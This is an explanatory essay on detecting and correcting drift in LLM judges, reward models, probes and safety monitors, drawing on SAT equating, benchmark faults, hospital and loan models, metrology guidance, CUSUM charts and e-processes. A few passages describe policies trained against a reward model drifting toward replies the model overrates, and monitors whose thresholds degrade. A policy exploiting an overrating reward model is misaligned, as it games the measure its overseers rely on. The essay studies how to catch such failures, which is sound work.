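Data from 44 SAT administrations fit this account. In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) equated each new form through a single older one and compared the results with the conversions used for the SAT. The single-link results moved further from those conversions as the chain grew, and the researchers explained the movement with a random walk. They inferred the errors from how the conversions behaved.

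From 1994 to 2016, the SAT program linked each new form to four older ones, as Moses describes. Averaging four independent links halves the random error that each new form adds. It also makes a faulty link easier to spot, because its result differs from the other three.

Reusing an old form checks the chain directly. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compared a 2005 form with a 2010 form that students took in the same period. On a scale from 200 to 800, reading and mathematics scores had drifted upward by at most 5 points on average, which accumulated random error could explain. Writing scores had drifted by 11 points, probably for some other reason. The formula for a chain's standard error covers only random error, so it would not have predicted the writing result.

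*Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores* (Puhan, 2007) raises the concern that two parallel chains may drift apart until their scores are no longer comparable. The same could happen if two product teams start with the same judge and maintain separate versions of it. With the errors assumed above, the difference between their scales has a standard error of 0.042 after nine links each.

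### When small errors multiply

Calibration errors can multiply when a system combines many readings into one measure of evidence. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems that write an answer, score it automatically, revise it and score it again, and must decide when an answer is good enough to release. Such a system might release the first answer whose score would occur only 5% of the time on a task it cannot solve. But with 20 independent attempts at such a task, the chance that at least one reaches that score by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

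Cho and Sun propose a rule that allows for repeated attempts. They collect the scores of wrong answers that the evaluator had rated highly. The system compares each new score with this pool and assigns it a number between 0 and M, which is large if few of the wrong answers scored as high. It multiplies these numbers from round to round and releases an answer when the product reaches 1/α.

The conversion ensures that, on tasks the system can't solve, each number averages at most 1. The running product of these numbers is called an e-process, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α on such tasks is at most α. With α = 0.05, the system waits until the product reaches 20 before releasing an answer, so it releases answers on at most 5% of the tasks it can't solve, however many rounds it runs.

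The guarantee depends on the pool staying representative. If wrong answers begin to score higher than those in the pool, the numbers can average more than 1. Let ε be the largest change that this mismatch makes to the probability of any result in a single round. Because no number exceeds M, the average can rise to at most 1 + Mε. Over T rounds, the possible excess multiplies:

probability of a false release ≤ α × (1 + Mε)^T

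With α = 0.05, M = 2 and ε = 0.001, the bound grows as follows:

| Rounds | Upper bound on false release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

After about 1,500 rounds the bound passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The 37% is an upper bound. The true rate could stay far below it if the mismatch pushed some rounds towards release and others away from it, or even fall below 5% if wrong answers began to score lower. Cho and Sun's own coding experiment used ten rounds per task, where a mismatch of this size hardly matters. The theorem is more worrying for systems that accumulate evidence over thousands of cases, because a check can easily miss such a small ε. To estimate a 5% probability with a standard error of 0.001, a team would need about 47,500 labelled cases. Cho and Sun suggest rebuilding the pool when the system, the evaluator or the mix of tasks changes.

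### Nine years of hospital predictions

Direct evidence on slow drift in LLM judges covers short periods, such as the five weeks of the Netflix test. Hospitals have much longer records for their risk models, which predict events such as kidney injury or death. Later medical records show whether the event occurred.

The longest of these records is the nine-year study of acute kidney injury from the first section. The models' predicted probabilities drifted, although their rankings stayed accurate. Guan and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in the injury rate and in the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes.

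A gradual change in the injury rate can look harmless when each year is compared only with the one before. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10%, which is correct at first, but the true rate falls by half a percentage point a year. After nine years the true rate is 5.5%, and the model predicts almost twice as many injuries as occur. If the risk has fallen equally for everyone, the patients the model ranks highest are still those in most danger.

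Other hospital studies in the same review found drift over shorter periods. Five heart surgery risk models lost accuracy on British data from 2012 to 2019. Four models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals stayed useful for more than a year before gradual decline made retraining advisable. The speed of drift in hospital models is a poor guide to drift in LLM judges, because a provider can replace a judge's model overnight.

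### Faults that went unnoticed for a year or more

Experts can use a faulty instrument for a long time without noticing. In three recent cases involving benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI models, the fault lasted for about a year or longer.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Automatic tests check whether a model has fixed the fault described in each problem. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious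 flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the task description, while others checked for features that the description did not include.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the sound problems could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. The flawed tests lowered scores and the leaked solutions raised them, so the two errors may have partly hidden each other. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

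Epoch AI found similar problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The wiki systems-analysis.ru dates the first 300 problems to February 2025 and another 50 to June 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that AI systems appear considerably better at mathematics on the corrected version, as one would expect if the old errors had lowered their scores.

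METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, made a statistical mistake in estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting software penalized steep curves, which made them all slightly too flat. When METR removed the penalty on March 3, 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the first version of the method to March 2025, so the error may have lasted a full year.

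| Benchmark | Fault | In use from | Corrected or dropped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Flawed tests and leaked solutions | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems | February 2025 | June 2026 | 15 months |
| METR's time horizons | Curves fitted too flat | March 2025 | March 2026 | Up to 12 months |

The flawed tests, the wrong problems and the statistical penalty were there from the start and were found late, so they are not examples of drift. The leaked solutions are a partial exception, since later models may have seen more of them, but OpenAI's audit covered only models that were current at the time. The three cases therefore suggest how long an error can go unnoticed, but not how quickly a sound instrument becomes unreliable.

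A fault that stays the same can do more harm as models improve. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 30% of the problems, a model that can solve 5% of them loses about 1.5 percentage points, while one that can solve 90% loses 27. Such faults may be found late partly because they barely lower weak models' scores. METR's mistake also affected weak and strong models differently, lowering the time horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

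### Errors that outlast the repair

Correcting an instrument does not correct the conclusions people have already drawn from it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) presented an updated trend about five weeks before the March correction. If a forecaster's chart shows four doublings in 16 months, or one every four months, and a correction lowers the last value by 20%, the corrected chart shows only 3.7 doublings, or one every 4.35 months. METR can update its own page, but a forecast based on the old values stays wrong until somebody recalculates it. A later section describes ways to restate old scores.

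This correction is small compared with METR's other uncertainties. METR's confidence intervals often extend to half or double the estimate, mainly because the result depends on which tasks the test includes. METR also suspects that noise in its estimates of task length makes the time horizons of the strongest models too high, a bias that more attempts at the same tasks would not remove. One analysis suggests a reduction of about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

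Training data can preserve an error for longer. Many teams use a judge's scores to select examples for the next version of a model. The 13-week judge would leave them with 5,200 scores that are too high by different amounts. The difference matters most when the team compares replies from different weeks:

| | True quality | Bias | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from week 1 | 0.75 | +0.01 | 0.76 |
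| Reply from week 12 | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.82 |

A model trained on this pair learns to prefer the worse reply. Recalibrating the judge in week 13 doesn't change the scores already recorded, so the team has to rescore the replies and may have to retrain the model. The same applies to policies that keep the errors of an earlier reward model.

Decisions based on flawed evaluation data are harder to correct than the data itself. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its safety decisions. When it dropped the benchmark, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too, so developers who followed the recommendation had switched to another flawed benchmark. The paper also warns that flawed evaluations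 can misrepresent the case for a system's safety and influence research priorities.

After finding a bias, a team can review the decisions that it might have changed. Suppose the 13-week judge scored one chatbot at 0.78 in week 2 and another at 0.78 in week 10, and the team released both because they exceeded the required 0.75. The check in week 13 reveals a bias of 0.13 but not when it arose. If the bias grew steadily, the first chatbot's true quality was 0.76, which met the requirement, but the second's was only 0.68. Both releases were justified if the whole bias appeared in week 12, and neither was if it appeared in week 1. To find out, the team needs human graders to score stored replies from the weeks in question.

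## How often to check, and what should trigger a check

More frequent checks would have shown more precisely when the 13-week judge became biased. But human labels cost money, so a team with a fixed budget has to make each check smaller to check more often, and a small check can miss the drift.

### How many labelled items a check needs

Suppose a team has just recalibrated a judge, so its bias is zero. Some time later, human graders score n of the replies the judge has scored, and the team subtracts their scores from the judge's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.3/√n. The usual test reports drift when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which happens by chance 5% of the time. A real shift has an 80% chance of setting off the test if it exceeds that limit by another 0.84 standard errors,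 which makes 2.8 in all. The team therefore needs

n = (2.8 × standard deviation / shift)²

| Shift to detect | Labelled items | Cost at $3.50 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71 | $250 |
| 0.05 | 282 | $990 |
| 0.02 | 1,764 | $6,200 |
| 0.01 | 7,056 | $24,700 |

Detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many labels. The number required doubles if the team compares the new bias estimate with an earlier one from an equally large sample, because both estimates contain noise.

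Suppose a team has a budget of 1,764 labels a quarter, and the bias jumps by 0.02 at the start of the quarter. A single check at the end that uses all the labels has an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If the team instead runs 13 weekly checks with about 136 labels each, each check has a 12% chance. The chance that at least one of the 13 raises an alarm is 81%, but an alarm is weak evidence of drift because that chance would be 49% without any. If the team tightens the test so that the chance of at least one false alarm across the 13 checks is 5%, their combined chance of detecting the shift drops to 21%.

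For a jump of 0.10, the weekly checks are better. The first one detects it 97% of the time, while the quarterly check leaves it in place for 13 weeks. A team can get some of the benefits of both by labelling a few replies every week and also testing the pooled labels at the end of the quarter. Passing a weekly check does not prove stability, though. An average difference of 0.01 across 136 labels still has a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.06.

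To measure average bias, it is usually better to collect one label on each of many replies than several labels on each of a few. Suppose the variance is 0.09, of which 0.05 comes from disagreement between graders. Using three graders per reply instead of one would cut the number of replies needed to detect a shift of 0.05 from 282 to 178, but would raise the number of labels from 282 to 534.

Monitors need a separate calculation, because a yes-or-no alarm has a different spread. A team needs about 980 harmless prompts to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% with the same test. The 1,000 stored prompts that Shire and Kim used to reset their thresholds would be just enough.

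### The cheapest interval

A team can choose its interval by weighing the price of checks against the harm from bias. Let a check cost c, and let each unit of bias cost k per week. If the bias grows at a rate r and every check brings it back to zero, it averages rT/2 over an interval of T weeks, so

cost per week = c/T + k × r × T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

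T = √(2c / (k × r))

With c = $1,000, k = $50,000 and the judge's drift of 0.01 a week, T is two weeks, and checks and bias each cost $500 a week. With the 13-week interval, checks would cost only $77 a week, but bias would cost $3,250. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25%.

Sudden faults lead to nearly the same formula. If faults arrive at random, on average λ per week, and each adds a bias of b that lasts until the next check, then

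T = √(2c / (k × λ × b))

A fault of 0.13 once per quarter gives λ × b = 0.01 and again an interval of two weeks. This calculation assumes that two faults rarely occur in the same interval and that the next check finds each one. If a check finds a fault only half the time and a better check isn't practical, the best interval shrinks to about 1.2 weeks.

The answer also depends on how harm grows with bias. A small bias may change only the closest decisions, while a large one changes many. If the weekly cost is q × bias², the average cost of bias becomes q × r² × T²/3, and the best interval is

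T = (3c / (2 × q × r²))^(1/3)

With q = $1,000,000, a bias of 0.05 costs $2,500 a week under both rules, which makes them comparable:

| Drift per week | Best interval, harm proportional to bias | Best interval, harm proportional to bias squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 4.0 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
| 0.01 | 2.0 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.04 | 1.0 week | 1.0 week |

A team that doesn't know its drift rate, r, should plan for the average of the plausible rates rather than the middle one, because the harm from bias is proportional to r. If 0.0025 and 0.04 are equally likely, the average is 0.021 and the best interval is 1.4 weeks. If harm grows with the square of the bias, the team should use the average of r² instead, which gives fast drift more weight and shortens the interval to 1.2 weeks.

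These formulas assume that a check measures the bias exactly, but a $1,000 check does not. At $3.50 a label, it covers 285 labels, which give a standard error of 0.018, almost as large as the 0.02 bias that builds up in two weeks. If the team corrects the judge by the measured amount every time, the correction includes this measurement error. The average size of the bias is then about 0.017 instead of 0.01, and the total cost rises from $1,000 to about $1,350 a week. Checking every two weeks is still reasonable, because for the same spending on labels, the total would be about $1,530 a week with weekly checks of half the size and about $1,600 with checks of twice the size every four weeks.

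Waiting for a statistically significant result before correcting the judge would be a mistake. The 285-label check would find the bias of 0.02 significant only 20% of the time, so the drift would usually go uncorrected.

The same imprecision makes the drift rate hard to estimate. One such check, two weeks after a recalibration, estimates the weekly rate with an error of about 0.009, nearly as large as the rate. After 13 weeks the error is 0.0014. A team therefore needs several checks before it has a reliable r to put into the formula.

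### How metrologists use the record of past checks

Laboratory scales and thermometers also drift. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that measurement processes often deteriorate with time or use. According to its *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), a single calibration gives only a one-time reference, while periodic recalibration keeps a bound on the error.

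Two international bodies, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), publish joint guidance on choosing the interval. The current edition is ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022). Laboratories choose a first interval by judgment, considering the accuracy they need, the instrument's tendency to drift, how heavily they will use it, and data on similar devices. ILAC and OIML advise calibrating new equipment more often at first, and they describe several ways to revise the interval later. The simplest is the "staircase":

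1. Set the largest error that the work can tolerate, called the maximum permissible error.
2. At the end of the interval, calibrate the instrument and record its error before adjusting anything.
3. If the error is within a chosen percentage of the maximum, lengthen the next interval or leave it unchanged.
4. If the error is larger, shorten the next interval.
5. Repeat this at every calibration, but don't let the interval become extremely long.

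The last step limits the damage when an instrument fails a calibration, because the laboratory may have to withdraw or repeat much of the work it has done since the previous one.

The 2022 edition leaves the percentage in step 3 to the laboratory. Its predecessor, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), gave 80% as an example and shortened the interval only when the error exceeded the full maximum. Suppose the owners of the 13-week judge tolerate a bias of 0.05, start with a two-week interval, lengthen it by half after a good result and halve it after a bad one. They find biases of 0.02, 0.03 and then 0.045 after 4.5 weeks. Under the 2007 rule, 0.045 is too large to lengthen the interval but not large enough to shorten it, so the interval can stay at 4.5 weeks. Under the 2022 rule with the same 80%, any bias above 0.04 shortens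 the interval, so they halve it, and it keeps swinging between about two and six weeks.

The staircase works poorly when the check is imprecise. If a judge's true bias is 0.06, a check with 285 labels would measure it as below 0.04 about 13% of the time. The judge's owners would then lengthen the interval between checks, even though the judge was already out of tolerance.

A laboratory can also plot past errors on a control chart, separate the average drift from the scatter, and calculate an interval from both. It can count hours of use, which measure wear more directly than calendar time, much as a team might count scored replies. Or it can run a quick daily test of a few critical properties and order a full calibration only when the test fails. ILAC and OIML rate this "black box" method high on reliability and low on effort, but they caution that the instrument may fail in a property the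 test doesn't cover, and that the test equipment may drift.

### Why a good record misleads during training

All of these methods assume that past behaviour is a guide to the future, which is unsafe when a reward model is being used to train a policy. Early checks are likely to look good because the policy still writes replies like those in the reward model's training data. A staircase would therefore lengthen the interval just as the risk increases. In the medical training run described earlier, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240. If engineers had first checked at step 40 and lengthened the interval by half after every good result, their next checks would have been at steps 100, 190 and 325. Quality would have begun to fall during the last of these intervals, which is more than three times as long as the first.

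The definition of drift that ILAC and OIML use also excludes changes in what the instrument measures. Training against a reward model changes the replies it scores and favours the ones it overrates, whereas people don't choose objects to weigh by how much the scale overestimates their weight.

Pooling records from several instruments becomes risky for the same reason. A laboratory with 50 thermometers of one model can learn about each from the others' records. But the larger story-writing policy peaked earlier, which suggests that two copies of the same reward model may lose accuracy at different speeds if they train different policies.

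Scheduling checks by use rather than elapsed time holds up best, with use measured by KL divergence. The interval between checks should still shorten as the policy's behavior becomes less familiar, regardless of what earlier checks found.

### Fixed dates and known events

A calendar trigger starts a check on a fixed date. An event trigger starts one after a known change, such as a new judge model, an edited scoring prompt or the fine-tuning of a model whose activations feed a probe. Event triggers avoid unnecessary checks when the team knows about every change, but drift caused by a change the team doesn't know about can go undetected.

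Suppose a judge suffers four faults a year, each adding a bias of 0.13. Two come with updates that the provider announces, half a year apart, and two come without warning. With the costs used above, a fault costs $6,500 for every week it lasts. If each check finds and removes any fault, the yearly costs are:

| Rule | Checks | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | $26,000 | $26,000 | $52,000 |
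| After announced updates only | $2,000 | $169,000 | $171,000 |
| After announced updates and every 2.8 weeks | $20,400 | $18,400 | $38,800 |

If the provider had announced all four changes, checking only after updates would have cost just $4,000. The two silent faults are expensive because each lasts 13 weeks on average, until the next update prompts a check.

Metrologists combine event-based triggers with a time limit. NIST (2019) allows a laboratory to calibrate when a result looks suspect or an outside test points to a change, but the laboratory must also state a maximum number of years between calibrations. NIST considers the instruction "calibration as needed" unacceptable.

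For probes, whether an extra check pays off depends on the kind of update. With monthly checks, a probe damaged by an update can stay in use for about two weeks on average. In Duan's experiments, 43% of probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC after fine-tuning with an adapter, compared with 2% after quantization. A $200 test right after fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile if a damaged probe costs more than about $230 a week. After quantization, the same test is worthwhile only if the damage costs more than about $5,300 a week. This supports Duan's rule of testing after every fine-tuning, but the rule also needs a maximum time between checks because traffic can change without any update.

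### Poor performance as a trigger

A performance trigger prompts recalibration based on the instrument's measured error. It avoids unnecessary recalibrations but doesn't save the work of checking, because measuring the error requires a steady supply of labels.

Kleinkop and colleagues compared such a trigger with a schedule for their shop-chatbot judge. They ran streams of 500 conversation turns through it. Right after each turn, the software received the average of three human scores on the 1-to-5 scale. At certain points it ran an optimization pass, which searched for a better scoring prompt using the turns labelled so far. The researchers measured the judge's mean absolute error, the average gap between its score and the human score.

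The schedule placed passes after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, with each gap about 1.5 times as long as the one before. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream. The judge therefore scored 51 turns from the new mix before the next scheduled pass.

The shift hurt some methods badly. One of them, Rubric Synthesis, has a stronger model write twelve candidate scoring rubrics and keeps the best one, or the current rubric if none is better. In one type of stream, a medium-sized version had reduced the error to 0.36 by the time of the shift. The error then jumped to 1.10 and rose to 1.33 after the scheduled pass, about twice that of the original, unoptimized prompt. It fell to 0.44 only after the pass at turn 417.

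A scheduled prompt recalibration can fail if its data are out of date, which probably explains part of the delay. By default, the software used turns since the last pass to write new prompts and turns from the interval before that to compare them. At turn 265, half of the turns used for writing and all of those used for comparison came from before the shift, so the software selected a prompt for conditions that no longer existed.

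In the trigger experiment, the software tracked the average error over the latest 20 or 50 turns and ran a pass when it reached 0.4 or 0.6. It then emptied the window, so at least another 20 or 50 turns had to arrive before the next pass. Kleinkop and colleagues tested these four settings on one type of stream with one judge model. They used both Rubric Synthesis and GEPA, which revises prompts by having a language model reflect on past mistakes. The table lists the median error over the whole stream, where lower is better.

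| Trigger | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns, error 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 20 turns, error 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50 turns, error 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 50 turns, error 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Six of the eight triggered settings had a lower error than the schedule, one tied, and one was worse by 0.03. The advantage is less certain than it looks for GEPA, because the paper's main results give an error of 0.55 for what appears to be the same scheduled condition. Against that figure, two of GEPA's four improvements shrink to 0.01.

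The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of a trigger from that of more frequent passes. The most responsive setting ran the most passes and had the lowest error with both methods. Its threshold of 0.4 was below the judge's average error for the whole stream, so the trigger probably fired at many of its opportunities (up to 25), while the schedule allowed only six passes. A fixed schedule with a pass every 20 turns might have done as well, but Kleinkop and colleagues did not test one.

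They repeated each condition only three times and call the trigger experiment exploratory. Their feedback was also immediate and nearly perfect, which favours a fast trigger. A team that scores 400 replies a week and labels 5% of them needs a week to fill a 20-item window, and longer if the graders have a backlog. With few labels, a performance trigger behaves much like a small periodic check and has the same trouble detecting small shifts.

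### Nine years of loan predictions

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used records of about 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 to predict defaults, then simulated its use in each of the next nine years under four maintenance policies.

The first policy never changed the model. The second recalibrated the model's probabilities every year, using the previous year's outcomes, without changing how it ranked borrowers. The third retrained the model every year on the previous three years of loans. The fourth used a trigger, comparing the characteristics of the year's loans with those of recent years and doing nothing if they were similar. After a moderate change, it recalibrated the model if the probabilities had also become inaccurate. After a large change,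 it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if its performance had become poor.

Rahman and Tabassum used AUC to measure ranking and defined calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. They calculated volatility by adding the sizes of each year's changes in the two measures, then averaging the totals across years. Recalibrating cost one unit and retraining cost five.

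| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but less stable from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that it overreacted to short-term changes. If, for instance, a bias fluctuated independently each year with a standard deviation of 0.02, subtracting last year's bias would leave an error with a standard deviation of 0.028, because the error would include both years' fluctuations. The correction helps only with bias that persists. If a judge's bias swings back and forth, the team should correct it by less than the measured amount or average several checks first.

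The triggered policy kept more than half of the gain in AUC from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. It retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, which should cost seven units, but the table lists twelve. The other five are probably for initial training, which the table leaves out of the cost of the never-updated model. The triggered policy may therefore save more than the table suggests.

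The trigger's low volatility is weaker evidence for it. Rahman and Tabassum tried many thresholds on the same nine years and picked one that gave low volatility at moderate cost, which a lender could not do in advance. The confidence intervals for all four policies also overlap. Yearly retraining gave the best ranking and the lowest calibration error, so the case for the trigger depends on cost. In practice, a lender would also have to wait longer for its labels, since a loan issued in December can default well into the next year or later.

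The trigger's first step is useful beyond lending because it needs no labels. A chatbot team can compare this week's questions with last month's at little cost and buy human labels when the two sets differ. This comparison would miss a change in the judge if the questions stayed the same, so it cannot replace periodic checks.

### The intervals that guidelines suggest

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organizations monitoring AI recalibrate alert thresholds and statistical baselines both at set intervals, for example monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters and large shifts in the data. It also proposes that they record and validate each decision. The proposal comes from a workshop paper and is not binding. The paper lists the standards, laws or studies behind most of its monitoring guidelines,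 but lists none for this one.

Under the cost formula, with a $1,000 check and a drift of 0.01 a week, monthly checks are cheapest if a bias of 0.01 causes about $106 of harm a week, and quarterly checks are cheapest if it causes about $12. The $12 figure may be right for a judge that produces a background statistic, but it seems far too low for a monitor that guards against dangerous misuse. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend closer monitoring for riskier systems.

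They also advise organizations to set a target for the average time it takes to detect an incident. A team can set a similar target for detecting faults in its instruments and use it to decide how often to check. If faults start at random times and every check finds them, they last half the interval between checks on average, so a one-week target requires a check every two weeks. With shorter targets, repeated human checks soon become impractical, and tests that run on every item become more suitable.

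A team should also review its checking interval as results come in. ILAC and OIML recommend against fixed intervals unless a standard or prescribed method requires one, and the 2007 edition of their guidance said that intervals based on "engineering intuition" and never reviewed were not reliable enough. By that standard, a quarterly schedule chosen once and never reviewed would not be reliable enough either.

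User complaints should also trigger checks. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. If several users report harmful replies that a monitor had passed, its owners have reason to check the monitor that day, even if the next scheduled check is a month away.

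## Detecting drift continuously without constant false alarms

A team that wants to find drift within days has to test its instrument often, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. In the previous section, 13 weekly tests at the 5% level had a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance rises to

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream of data, even when the model is stable. Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, doesn't help, because the overall average will also eventually cross the test's limit.

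Stricter tests would prevent most false alarms but, as the previous section showed, would often miss small shifts. This is because each test uses only the current week's results. A year of slightly high results would be strong evidence of bias, even if no single week looked remarkable.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps the evidence from earlier measurements. After each measurement, the software updates a running total S:

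S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the number of standard deviations by which the new measurement is above its normal level (negative if below), and k is a small allowance. While nothing has changed, x averages zero and the allowance keeps pulling S back towards zero. After a lasting upward shift larger than k, S climbs, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit h. A second total, with the sign of x reversed, detects downward shifts.

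*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on industrial quality control, works through a simulated run with k = 0.5 and h = 5. After the seventh measurement, the true level rises by about 1.3 standard deviations.

| Measurement | x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (before the shift) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
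| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on the fifth measurement after the shift. A conventional chart, which reacts only to single measurements more than three standard deviations from normal, never raises one in this run. The chapter also lists the average number of measurements each method needs before an alarm:

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Single measurements | CUSUM | CUSUM starting at h/2 |
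|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Checking single measurements detects a large shift slightly sooner, so factories often run both checks. The setting in the last column, which starts S halfway to the limit, suits a newly repaired instrument. It shortens the wait for an alarm if the repair failed, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

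For the judge checked with 136 labels a week in the previous section, a constant bias of 0.02 is about 0.8 standard errors. By the same kind of calculation, the CUSUM would need about 16 weeks to detect it, and single weekly checks with a three-standard-error limit would need about 76. The CUSUM's advantage is smaller for the judge whose bias grows by 0.01 a week, because the bias soon becomes large enough for a single check to detect. Ignoring noise, S passes 5 in week 6, when the bias is 0.06, while single checks would have about a two-in-three chance of raising an alarm by week 7.

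To set up a CUSUM, a team has to decide which shift it wants to catch, since k is usually half that shift, and how many false alarms it can tolerate, which determines h. The hardest part is knowing the normal level and standard deviation of the measurements. An estimate of the normal level from one weekly check is typically off by about one standard error. The values of x then average 1 or −1 instead of zero, and the CUSUM raises a false alarm after about ten weeks instead of nine years.

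Even with a perfect baseline, a CUSUM gives rare false alarms. One false alarm in 465 weekly measurements is tolerable, but if the team ran the same CUSUM on each of 400 replies a week, it would get about 45 a year, so it would need a much higher limit.

### Betting against stability

An e-process gives a stronger guarantee. Cho and Sun use one to decide when an AI system may release an answer (see the earlier section on accumulating errors). It can also detect drift if each new observation settles a bet on whether something has changed.

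Suppose a pass/fail judge disagrees with human graders on 10% of replies just after recalibration. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate has risen to 20%. Each disagreement multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. If the rate is still 10%, the average factor is

0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the rate has really risen to 20%, the average factor is 1.11. Seven labelled replies might go like this:

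| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and graders | agree | disagree | disagree | agree | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| Wealth | 0.89 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 12.6 | 25.3 |

The alarm limit is 1/α, as in Cho and Sun's rule. With α = 0.05, the limit is 20, which the gambler passes at the seventh reply. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching the limit is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

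To see why, suppose the gambler had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20 and stopped playing at that point. The average final wealth would then exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a game with no favourable bets. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that Ville called the result a theorem of gamblers' ruin, because someone who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The 5% limit applies to the chance of ever reaching $20, so the team can look after every reply, for as many years as it likes, and its total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

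The true chance is usually lower, partly because wealth tends to jump past the limit, as it did from 12.6 to 25.3. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives smaller limits for teams that decide in advance how long they will monitor. These limits trigger alarms sooner, but monitoring past the chosen end may break the guarantee.

The guarantee limits false alarms, but how soon the alarm follows a real change depends on the bet. If the disagreement rate doubles to 20%, the gambler above needs about 67 replies to reach $20. If it rises only to 12%, the gambler's money still grows by about 2% per reply on average, but only because of a few lucky streaks. In a typical run it shrinks by about 2% per reply and will probably never reach $20. A gambler who bets on exactly 12% would reach $20 after about 1,400 replies. Since nobody knows the size of the drift beforehand,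 practical methods split the money across several bets or adjust the bet as data come in.

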